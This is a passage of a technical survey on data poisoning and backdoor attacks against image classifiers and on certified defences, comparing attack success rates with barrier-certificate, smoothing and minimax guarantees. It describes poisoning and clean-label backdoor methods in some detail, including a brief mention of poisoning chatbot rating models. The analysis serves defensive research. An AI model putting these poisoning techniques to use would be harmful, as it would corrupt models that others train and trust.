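The poison consists of images altered to fool a network that has already been trained. For example, a picture of a dog might gain features that this network associates with cats but keep the label "dog". A victim network trained on such images learns to associate those features with dogs, so it misclassifies real cats. The victim network reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned images it was trained on, but only 6% on the unaltered originals.

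All the poisoned training sets below stay within 8/255 of the same CIFAR-10 images.

| Change to the training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Random noise | 90.5% |
| TensorClog (2019) | 84.2% |
| Gradient alignment (2021) | 53.7% |
| DeepConfuse (2019) | 31.1% |
| Unlearnable examples (2021) | 19.9% |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 6.3% |

Worst-case accuracy at radius 8/255 is at most 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing, though someone who had tested only TensorClog might have put it at 84%. No sound certificate for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can therefore guarantee useful accuracy at this radius if the attacker can alter every image. At 4/255, the attack that gave the 6.3% bound still cut accuracy to 40%, and a variant cut it to 24%. On ImageNet, the variant cut accuracy from 66.6% to 3.6% at 4/255.

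These limits depend on the attacker being able to poison all the training data. When half of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, accuracy was 92.2%, about the same as training on the clean half alone. When only a tenth were clean, it was still 85.3%. The poisoned images were of almost no use for training, but they did little further harm.

The limits also depend on the training procedure. Adversarial training, which generates new perturbed copies of the images throughout training, reached 83% accuracy on the poisoned data. That figure is not certified, because the attacker had not designed the poison to defeat adversarial training.

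### What newer attacks add

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, repeated gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% of the training set. They took 100 test images of planes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, with 59% of the attempts succeeding in every run and 17% succeeding in fewer than 40% of runs.

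How often an image was classified correctly during training on clean data, counted across many networks, partly predicted whether it would resist the attack. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the planes classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time against those classified correctly least often. This measure did not work consistently on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

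Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should report success on the hardest targets, which they call a worst-case evaluation. This is the worst case for the attacker, whereas a certificate concerns the worst case for the defender, so every successful attack counts against it. In a typical run, an attacker with this budget can change at least 79% of the predictions for these planes, so a sound method could certify at most 21% as correct. Even on a hard target, a picture of a car that clean networks almost always classified correctly, the attack succeeded 22% of the time.

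They also compute a lower bound on the share of poisoned data that an attack needs to reach one particular set of parameters that misclassifies the target. The bound resembles a certificate, but it doesn't cover attacks that aim for other parameters that also misclassify the target.

Backdoor attacks have also improved. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that succeeds 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Under the same limits, many earlier clean-label attacks had success rates near zero. A defender who used those earlier attacks to estimate the risk in April 2026 would have learned by the end of May that the estimate was too low.

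### Attacked radii beside a certified one

The radii in these attacks are hundreds of times larger than the one at which FullCert gives a guarantee for images.

| | Gradient matching | Fowl and colleagues | FullCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, colour, ten classes | CIFAR-10 | handwritten 1s and 7s |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 and four others | three fully connected layers |
| Training images that may change | 1% | all | all |
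| ℓ∞ radius | 0.031 to 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.0001 |
| Test input | fixed | fixed | may move by 0.0001 |
| Result | one chosen image misclassified in 45% to 90% of runs | 6% to 11% accuracy | about 60% certified accuracy |

The FullCert result is for training from scratch, on a task where guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Its certified radius is a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, while the attacks change pixels by 8 or 16 levels.

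The ratio of 300 to 600 does not measure how loose FullCert is. Telling 1s from 7s is much easier than classifying CIFAR-10, so the true worst case at 8/255 could do far less damage on digits. FullCert also covers changes to the test input, which neither attack makes. To measure the looseness, someone would have to attack FullCert's own model at increasing radii and find the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds.

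Lorenz and colleagues blame loose bounds for most of the problem, but they also point to unstable training and an adversary that controls every input. Loose bounds are a plausible explanation because interval boxes grow quickly during training.

### Learning a barrier from poisoned training runs

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues report much larger radii in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They run many attacks and use the results to learn a region of parameter space that poisoned training should not leave. They aim to find a radius within which poisoning lowers accuracy on the whole test set by at most a chosen amount α.

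The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier certificates to prove that a system never reaches a dangerous state. Here the state is the parameter vector θ, and one training step on poisoned data D′ turns θ into f(θ, D′). Parameters are unsafe if their test accuracy is more than α below that of clean training. A function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible starting θ.
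2. B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ.
3. If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B(f(θ, D′)) ≤ 0 for every D′ in T(D).

Training starts in the region where B ≤ 0, no step leaves that region, and the region contains no unsafe parameters. The final model is therefore safe. The same kind of induction justifies the growing boxes of interval methods, but here one fixed region has to work for every step. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the proof is sound and covers every attack in T(D).

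If the second condition counted every inaccurate network as unsafe, an untrained network, which classifies at chance level, would be both a permitted starting point and unsafe, and no function could satisfy the first two conditions. Taheri and colleagues avoid this by comparing each step with clean training at the same step. But B depends only on θ, not on time, so it cannot distinguish an untrained network at the start from an equally bad one at the end.

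Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a network with millions of parameters, so Taheri and colleagues train a second, small network to act as B:

- They run between 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned training runs at a range of radii and label each final model safe or unsafe.
- They record the empirical radius, the largest sampled radius at which accuracy stayed within α of the clean level.
- They train B to meet the three conditions on these samples, starting from the empirical radius and lowering it if B cannot fit.
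- They test B on N̂ new poisoned runs.

The test is called a scenario program. It looks for the smallest margin η ≤ 0 such that

- B(θᵢ) ≤ η for the sampled starting parameters,
- −B(θᵢ) ≤ η for the sampled unsafe parameters, and
- B(f(θᵢ, D′ᵢ)) ≤ η for the sampled parameters with B(θᵢ) ≤ 0.

Since B is now fixed, η is the largest of the left-hand sides. If η is negative, every sample meets its condition with a margin.

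### What 1,800 successful tests prove

The samples cannot show that the conditions hold everywhere, so the guarantee allows for exceptions. Let γ be the violation probability, the chance that a newly sampled case breaks a condition by more than the margin allows. With confidence 1 − β, it is at most γ if

N̂ ≥ ln β / ln(1 − γ).

If the violation probability were above γ, each sample would pass with probability below 1 − γ, and all N̂ samples would pass with probability below (1 − γ)^N̂. Setting this last bound equal to β and solving for N̂ gives the rule's formula.

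For MNIST, β = 0.0001 and N̂ = 1,800, so γ = 1 − 0.0001^(1/1,800) = 0.0051, which rounds to the reported 0.005. Reducing γ to exactly 0.005 would take 1,838 runs, and reducing it to one in a million would take 9.2 million.

The formula does not depend on the barrier. If a trainer made 1,800 independent poisoned runs and checked that each final model was accurate enough, the same calculation would give the same γ and β. The barrier would add something if the third condition held throughout training. But the sampled sets contain only the first and last parameters of each run, so the test covers one step from each end and none in between.

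Two details weaken the figure further. The sampled runs use various radii up to the certified one, and failures are most likely near the top of that range. If all the failures fell in the top tenth, an overall rate of 0.5% would mean a failure rate of 5% there. Also, when a test fails, the procedure lowers the radius and tries again, which gives it another chance to pass by luck.

### Results, and the comparison with RAB

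The table gives the main results for poisoned training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. PGD, which Fowl and colleagues also used, is a standard method for finding small changes that fool a trained network.

| Images | Sampled attack | Images altered | Norm | Accuracy maintained | Empirical radius | Certified radius | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 100% | ℓ∞ | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
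| MNIST | PGD | 100% | ℓ∞ | 80% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | PGD | 90% | ℓ2 | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | PGD | 90% | ℓ2 | 60% | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | backdoor | 10% | ℓ∞ | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| SVHN | backdoor | 10% | ℓ∞ | 60% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bullseye Polytope | 20% | ℓ2 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bullseye Polytope | 20% | ℓ2 | 60% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.015 |

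The MNIST radius of 0.13 is 1,300 times FullCert's and covers all ten digits. Taheri and colleagues use the same kind of attack to obtain both their certified and their empirical radii, so if that attack is weak, both will be too large. They call their certificates tight because the two radii are close, but the radii could be close even if both were too large.

The CIFAR-10 rows show how this could happen. Bullseye Polytope is designed to get one chosen image misclassified, not to lower overall accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues tried its objective on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the attack succeeded in under 4% of runs, compared with 90% for gradient matching.

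Taheri and colleagues also compare their radii with RAB's, and theirs are larger in every case. At 60% accuracy on MNIST, for instance, they list a radius of 0.19, against 0.14 for RAB.

The comparison uses ℓ∞ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 only for SVHN, whereas the Gaussian version of RAB certifies an ℓ2 total over all poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, the table lists an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 for RAB when a tenth of the images are poisoned. Changing every pixel of those 5,000 images by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 total of 196. With 1,000 models and the noise that Weber and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, RAB can certify a total of at most 0.49. The listed figure therefore cannot be a RAB guarantee against the adversary in that row unless the noise was hundreds of times stronger.

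On SVHN, both methods use the same norm, but one radius applies to each image and the other to the whole dataset. With 5,000 poisoned images, the two radii differ by a factor of 71. The guarantees also differ, since RAB certifies individual predictions against every attack within its radius. The comparison therefore does not show that either method is better.

### An attacker does not draw at random

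The abstract of the barrier paper describes a guarantee of safety under "worst-case" poisoning, but the theorem is weaker. Its proof assumes a probability distribution over parameters and poisonings, and the guarantee covers all but a fraction γ of the cases drawn from that distribution. An attacker can deliberately choose a poisoned training set from the uncovered fraction.

Suppose a defender certified CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 by sampling random noise. Fowl and colleagues found that such noise lowers accuracy by about four points, so 1,800 runs would very probably all stay within a tolerance of α = 10 points. The defender could then correctly state, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of noise patterns lower accuracy by more than that. But the same norm balls also contain the poison that lowers accuracy to 6%.

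Harmful poison can be this rare because many details must be right at once. If an attack works only when each of 20 training points moves in the correct one of two possible directions, a random draw will produce it about once in a million tries. A test with 1,800 random draws would miss it 99.8% of the time.

Taheri and colleagues sample from real attack algorithms, which is a much harder test than random noise. But their guarantee covers only what those algorithms tend to produce with the settings used, so it does not extend to attacks invented later.

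They also write that their guarantees are "independent of the corrupted fraction", although they fix that fraction when sampling for each experiment. The comparison with RAB lists an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 for keeping 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, from runs with 10% of the images poisoned, and uses the paper's symbol for training-time radii. Fowl and colleagues' poison stays within 0.031 and left five architectures with 6% to 11% accuracy when it covered every image. With a fifth of the images poisoned, accuracy was 93.7%. This is strong evidence that the fraction matters and that the radius would not hold for a fully poisoned training set, though it is not a strict counterexample because the training setups differ.

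Smoothing is also probabilistic, but in RAB the randomness comes from the defender. The attacker commits to a poisoned training set, and the defender then adds noise that the attacker could not predict. The two guarantees can be written side by side:

- **RAB:** for a given test input, the defender's noise produces a false certificate with probability at most β. A valid certificate covers every attack within the radius.
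- **Sampled barrier:** the defender's sample is misleading with probability at most β. Otherwise, the barrier conditions hold for all but a fraction γ of randomly drawn cases.

In both methods, the defender can make β as small as they like by using more computation, and the attacker's choices don't affect it. Only the barrier method also has γ, which more samples reduce but never bring to zero, and an attacker needs only one poisoned set that works.

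Taheri and colleagues are open about the relaxation. They first state the exact problem, in which the conditions must hold for all parameters and all permitted poisonings, and say that solving it would give a 100% guarantee. They judge it intractable and consider a small probability of violation acceptable from the standpoint of probabilistic safety. They report γ with their main results and describe the empirical radii as optimistic. In return for the weaker guarantee, the method works with any gradient-based optimiser and with networks of 11 million parameters, a size for which the sound step-by-step certifiers have no comparable results.

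This guarantee suits random errors. If faulty sensors disturb the training data in a known way, a defender can sample from that process, and γ is then the relevant probability. Against an attacker, the three barrier conditions would still give a full proof if verified for every parameter vector in the region and every permitted training set. Interval bounds on each training step could be used for this, but they would bring back the looseness that sampling avoids.

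## Whether the accuracy cost can be avoided

Some of the accuracy lost to certification comes from present methods, and better ones can recover part of it. Loose bounds lower certified accuracy, while added noise and training choices made to suit the certifier lower clean accuracy (accuracy when nobody attacks). But poisoning can also destroy information in the training data, and then no learner can recover the resulting loss, however much data or computing power it has. This limit may apply only to worst-case accuracy, or it may also force a learner to give up clean accuracy.

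### Two classes on a line

Suppose each example has one feature and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Within each class the feature has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the class means are 2μ apart. The learner has unlimited training data but is not given the midpoint between the means or told which class has the larger mean. The attacker can move every training point by up to ε but does not change the labels.

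Without an attack, the learner puts its threshold at the midpoint and correctly classifies a fraction Φ(μ) of new points, where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for smoothing. For μ = 1, this fraction is 84.1%.

If ε is at least μ, the attacker can move both classes onto the midpoint between them, so the training data would look the same if the classes had swapped positions. Any rule that is 60% accurate in one case is 40% accurate in the other, so no learner can guarantee more than 50% accuracy.

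If ε is smaller than μ, the attacker cannot merge the classes but can shift both in the same direction. Take μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and compare two possible worlds:

- The true midpoint is −0.5, and the attacker moves every point 0.5 to the right.
- The true midpoint is +0.5, and the attacker moves every point 0.5 to the left.

The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, with a midpoint of 0, so the learner must use the same rule in both. The rule with the best worst-case accuracy is a threshold at 0, which is 0.5 away from the true midpoint in each world. Accuracy is then Φ(1.5) = 93.3% on one class and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% on the other, an average of 81.2%. Any rule that does better in one world does worse in the other, so no learner can guarantee more than 81.2%.

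An ordinary learner that sets its threshold halfway between the two observed class means achieves this limit, because moving every point by at most 0.5 moves the threshold by at most 0.5. The table gives the best possible guarantee for μ = 1.

| ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | 84.1% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 75.6% | 50% |

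For small radii the loss grows with the square of ε, so halving the radius cuts the loss to a quarter. Accuracy drops suddenly at ε = 1 because the attacker can now hide which class is on the right. A learner that already knew this could still guarantee 73.9% accuracy.

Below ε = 1 this example has no trade-off, because the same simple rule is the best possible both on clean data and under attack. Its certified accuracy would still be lower than 81.2%, because an attacker who targets a single test point can flip the prediction for any point within 0.5 of the midpoint. Even an exact certificate for this learner therefore covers only 69.1% of test points.

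The limit also depends on what the learner knows from other sources. With 50 labelled points per class that the attacker cannot modify, the learner can locate the midpoint with a standard error of 0.1. That gives an average accuracy of 84.0%, which is more than the learner can guarantee at ε = 0.5 with any number of poisonable points.

Spreading the signal over many features helps an ℓ∞ attacker. Suppose the examples have 100 independent features, each with class means 0.2 apart. Clean accuracy is again 84.1%, but now a shift of 0.05 per feature is enough to lower it to 81.2%, and a shift of 0.1 can merge the classes.

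### Estimating from data that someone has moved

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) uses a general form of the same argument to study corrupted data. The modulus of continuity is the largest difference between the correct answers for any two distributions that the learner thinks possible and that are at most 2ε apart. If the attacker can move two distributions whose answers differ this much to the same point halfway between them, the learner must be wrong by at least half the difference in one of the two cases.

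The modulus also bounds the error from above. If the learner picks any possible distribution within ε of the data it sees, that distribution is within 2ε of the truth, so the error is at most the modulus. For losses that behave like distances, the best guarantee is therefore known to within a factor of about two. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) uses the same modulus for its lower bound on learning a whole distribution from contaminated samples.

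Zhu and colleagues measure an attack by its Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points must move to turn the clean distribution into the poisoned one. An attacker limited this way is stronger than a norm-bounded one, because it can leave most points alone and move a few a long way.

The difference matters when estimating a second moment, the average of a squared feature. Suppose the fourth moment is at most σ⁴. The attacker can hide a few extreme points by moving a share δ of the data from distance t to the centre, at an average cost of δt = ε. This changes the second moment by δt² = εt. The limit on the fourth moment requires δt⁴ ≤ σ⁴, so t is at most σ^(4/3)ε^(−1/3), and the error is of order

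σ^(4/3) ε^(2/3).

Zhu and colleagues prove this rate as an upper bound for unlimited data. An attacker who moves each point by at most ε can change the second moment by only about 2σε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.0002, compared with roughly 0.002 for the Wasserstein attacker. A lower bound for Wasserstein attacks therefore does not automatically apply to norm-bounded poisoning.

One exact result does carry over. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*, consider N points with d features, whose variances add up to at most dσ². The attacker shifts every point by the same vector, of ℓ2 length at most ε. The smallest mean squared error that any estimate of the mean can guarantee is

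ε² + dσ²/N.

The term dσ²/N is ordinary sampling error and shrinks with more data, but the term ε² does not. With one feature, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal at N = 100, so a million more points would at most halve the error. The attack moves no point further than ε, so a norm-bounded attacker who may change every point can carry it out.

Chao and Dobriban also analyse an attacker who sees all the data, coordinates the changes and is limited only in the root-mean-square distance the data points move. The best guarantee against this attacker is (ε + σ√(d/N))², at most twice as large as the earlier one. The plain average of the data is optimal against both attackers, so here too robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data.

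Arbitrary replacements are different because a single distant point can make an average arbitrarily inaccurate. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows that an attacker who replaces k of N points can reduce the effective sample size to N − 2k. If the attacker replaces 40 of 100 points, a learner can do no better than it could with 20 clean points.

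More flexible estimates may need a different method even when points move only slightly. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports a sharp rate for estimating the height of a probability density at one point, proved with help from GPT-5. The attacker alters points independently, with a limit of ε on the average movement, and the altered density must also be smooth. The best squared error has order

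max{ N^(−2s/(2s+d)), ε^(2s/(s+1+d/r)) },

where s measures how smooth the density is and r is the power used in averaging the distances. For one feature with s = 1 and r = 2, the two terms are N^(−0.67) and ε^(0.8). If N = 10,000, they are equal at a radius of about 0.0005, ignoring constants. Below that radius poisoning does not change the rate, and above it more data does not help. At ε = 0.01 the error has order 0.025 instead of 0.002.

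Ordinary local averaging still achieves the best rate, but only with a wider window. In the example with ε = 0.01, the width has order 0.16 instead of 0.05. The wider window blurs real detail, so the estimator is less accurate on clean data than it would be with the narrower one. The theorem does not show that every estimator with the same guarantee must lose accuracy on clean data.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

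Adversarial training defends against test-time attacks by minimising the adversarial loss. For each training example, this is the largest loss at any point within ε of it. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that it also limits the damage from clean-label poisoning, because for any model

clean loss on the original data ≤ adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

The proof works because if the attacker moved x to a point x′ within ε of it, then x is also within ε of x′. The largest loss within ε of x′ is therefore at least the loss at x. Averaging over all examples gives the inequality, however many points the attacker moved.

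The inequality can serve as a certificate. If a verifier for finished models proves that a network classifies 80% of the poisoned training images correctly throughout the ball of radius ε around each one, then the network also classifies at least 80% of the original images correctly, even though the defender has never seen them. The proof does not require tracking training or fixing a random seed.

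This certificate covers average accuracy on the training examples, not individual predictions, and extending it to new data requires a separate argument. The certificate also requires a proven bound on the adversarial loss. In practice, adversarial training only searches for the worst point in each ball, usually with PGD, and can miss it. Tao and colleagues suggest using certified training methods instead.

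The bound can be loose. If the attacker shifts both classes on the line by 0.5, the best adversarial accuracy on the poisoned data at that radius is 69.1%, but the resulting classifier is 81.2% accurate on clean data.

A defender can use the triangle inequality to bound in advance the lowest adversarial loss achievable on poisoned data, which the earlier inequality does not do. Since x′ is within ε of x, every point within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x. So if some model has a low adversarial loss at radius 2ε on the clean data, its loss at radius ε is also low on any poisoned version, and a trainer who finds the minimum does at least as well.

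Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images. FAT is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean training data | Most damaging attack | Least damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 9.4% | 61.4% |
| Random noise within the radius | 94.3% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
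| Adversarial, with PGD | 85.2% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| Adversarial, FAT | 87.4% | 84.2% | 89.0% |

PGD training lost 9.4 points of clean accuracy and FAT lost 7.2, but both stayed above 82% under every attack tested, consistent with the 83% that Fowl and colleagues measured on their own poison. None of these results establishes worst-case accuracy.

In further tests with an ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5, the best training radius was 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack. A smaller training radius may therefore be enough against known attacks, but the inequality gives no guarantee when the training radius is smaller than the attacker's.

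### When clean accuracy has to fall

Tao and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why the defence works. A two-worlds argument in the same model shows when a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has one strong feature, with class means of +1 and −1, and many weak features, with class means of +η and −η. All features have independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in this example. If η = 0.01 and there are 30,000 weak features, a classifier that uses all the features is 97.7% accurate, while one that uses only the strong feature is 84.1% accurate.

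An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 can reverse every weak feature, shifting its mean from +0.01 to −0.01 for one class and from −0.01 to +0.01 for the other. A model trained normally on the poisoned data uses the weak features backwards and is 15.9% accurate on clean data. A model trained adversarially at radius 0.02 ignores the weak features and is 84.1% accurate, whether its training data are clean or poisoned in this way.

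If the learner does not know in advance which way the weak features point, it cannot tell whether the direction it sees is the true one or an attacker has reversed it. Averaged over these two cases, the weak features carry no information about the class, so no rule can average more than 84.1% accuracy. Any rule that exceeds 84.1% when the data are clean must therefore fall below it when they are poisoned. To guarantee 84.1% under attack, the learner must give up 13.6 points of clean accuracy.

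This trade-off requires ε to be at least 2η. If ε is between η and 2η, the attacker can erase the weak features but cannot reverse them. A learner that knows their normal strength can then safely use them whenever they appear at that strength, so it loses no accuracy on clean data. The attacker can still hold its worst-case accuracy to 84.1% or less by erasing them.

### Poisoning aimed at adversarial training

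Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, showed that poisoning can undermine the test-time robustness that adversarial training was designed to provide. The attacker strengthens the weak features instead of reversing them, raising their means from η to η + ε. Adversarial training at radius ε discounts each feature by ε, which brings the weak features back to η. The model therefore relies on them as much as an ordinary classifier does.

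Such a model does well on clean test inputs, but a test-time attacker with ε = 2η can reverse the weak features. If the noise has a standard deviation slightly below 1/3 and there are at least 3/η² weak features, accuracy under test-time attack falls below 1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would keep its accuracy above 99%.

The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller but still clear. Both the poisoning and the test-time attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

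| Training data | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under test-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

This is consistent with the 2021 inequality, which concerns only clean loss. Clean accuracy rose by about six points, so a trainer who checked only that number would see no sign of the attack.

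The usual radius is too small because the two attacks add up, so a test input within ε of an original example can be 2ε away from its poisoned version. Tao and colleagues prove that with training at radius 2ε, low adversarial loss on the poisoned data always carries over to robustness at ε. In their Gaussian model, a radius of ε + η is enough and any smaller radius fails. On CIFAR-10, the best radius was 14/255, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points compared with training on clean data at the usual radius.

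### Attackers who respond as the model learns

Some models keep training on a stream of new data, such as user feedback, and an attacker can observe the model before choosing the next poisoned point. A certificate over T(D) covers this attacker only within a fixed training run, because a stream has no final dataset to certify.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the attacker's average success over an unlimited stream of data. At each step, with a fixed probability ρ, the attacker supplies the new point, chosen from a permitted set such as a ball around the mean of the data. The ball's radius therefore limits where the attacker can place poisoned points, not how far the attacker can move a genuine one.

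Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update and ℓ(θ) the attacker's objective. For any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average of ℓ is at most

max over θ and poisoned points z of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

In the proof, the changes in λ from step to step cancel over a long run, apart from the first and last values, so their average tends to zero. Adding these changes to ℓ therefore leaves its long-run average unchanged. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, the maximum of the sum is an upper bound on the long-run average of ℓ. The certifier searches for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

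Suppose a learner estimates a mean whose true value is 0 by moving its estimate slightly towards each new point. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and can choose any value from −4 to 4. Always choosing 4 pulls the estimate to about 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. If λ is a suitable multiple of θ², the certificate also approaches 0.04 as the learning rate falls. In that limit, the attacker can do no more damage by reacting to the learner than by always choosing 4.

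Bose and colleagues then use the certificate to design the learner. They choose its settings to minimise

clean loss + κ × certificate,

averaged over datasets similar to the one it will face. A larger κ gives up more clean performance for a better guarantee. For a linear classifier, the settings are the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty limits the attacker's influence but also makes it harder to fit clean data.

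They chose these settings on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 and then trained on 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. None of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certificate allowed. They also tested linear models that predict human ratings of a chatbot's answers, and found that a poor choice of settings left the model vulnerable.

Bose and colleagues' result for estimating a mean is harder to explain. The learner adds random noise at every step, and they report that noise chosen by their method greatly reduced the error under attack. But in the printed formulas, more noise increases both the clean loss and the certificate, so minimising the sum of the two would mean adding no noise.

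This design method lets a trainer trade performance on clean data for a guarantee, but it does not prove that the trade-off is necessary. It compares settings of one algorithm using an upper bound, so some of the apparent loss in performance may arise because the bound is loose.

### What the proofs assume

The results differ in which cost they prove and in what they assume.

| Setting | Main assumptions | Cost proved |
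|---|---|---|
| Two classes on a line | normal classes, midpoint and order unknown, every point movable | worst-case accuracy, for every learner |
| Mean estimation, Chao and Dobriban | mean unknown, every point movable | worst-case error, for every estimator |
| Density estimation, Dobriban | smooth density, limit on average movement | worst-case error, for every estimator |
| Weak features | their direction unknown, ε at least 2η, every point movable | a trade-off between clean and worst-case accuracy, for every learner |
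| Strengthened weak features, Tao and colleagues | normal classes, linear classifier, training radius below ε + η | test-time robustness, for adversarial training only |

None of these results proves that a learner must lose accuracy on a real image dataset. The attacks that reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6% set a limit only for ordinary training. People can still recognise the altered images, so the changes do not erase what the pictures show. But people rely on knowledge from outside the training set, and a two-worlds argument must assume that the learner has no such knowledge. A learner pretrained on trustworthy images may have some of it.

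The proven loss of accuracy also becomes very small when the attacker controls little of the data. In the two-class example with ε = 0.5, an attacker who can move 1% of each class shifts the midpoint by at most 0.005, which lowers accuracy by about 0.0003 percentage points. If a certificate for such a problem showed a much larger drop in worst-case accuracy, the drop would come from the certifier or the training method, not from a limit on learning.
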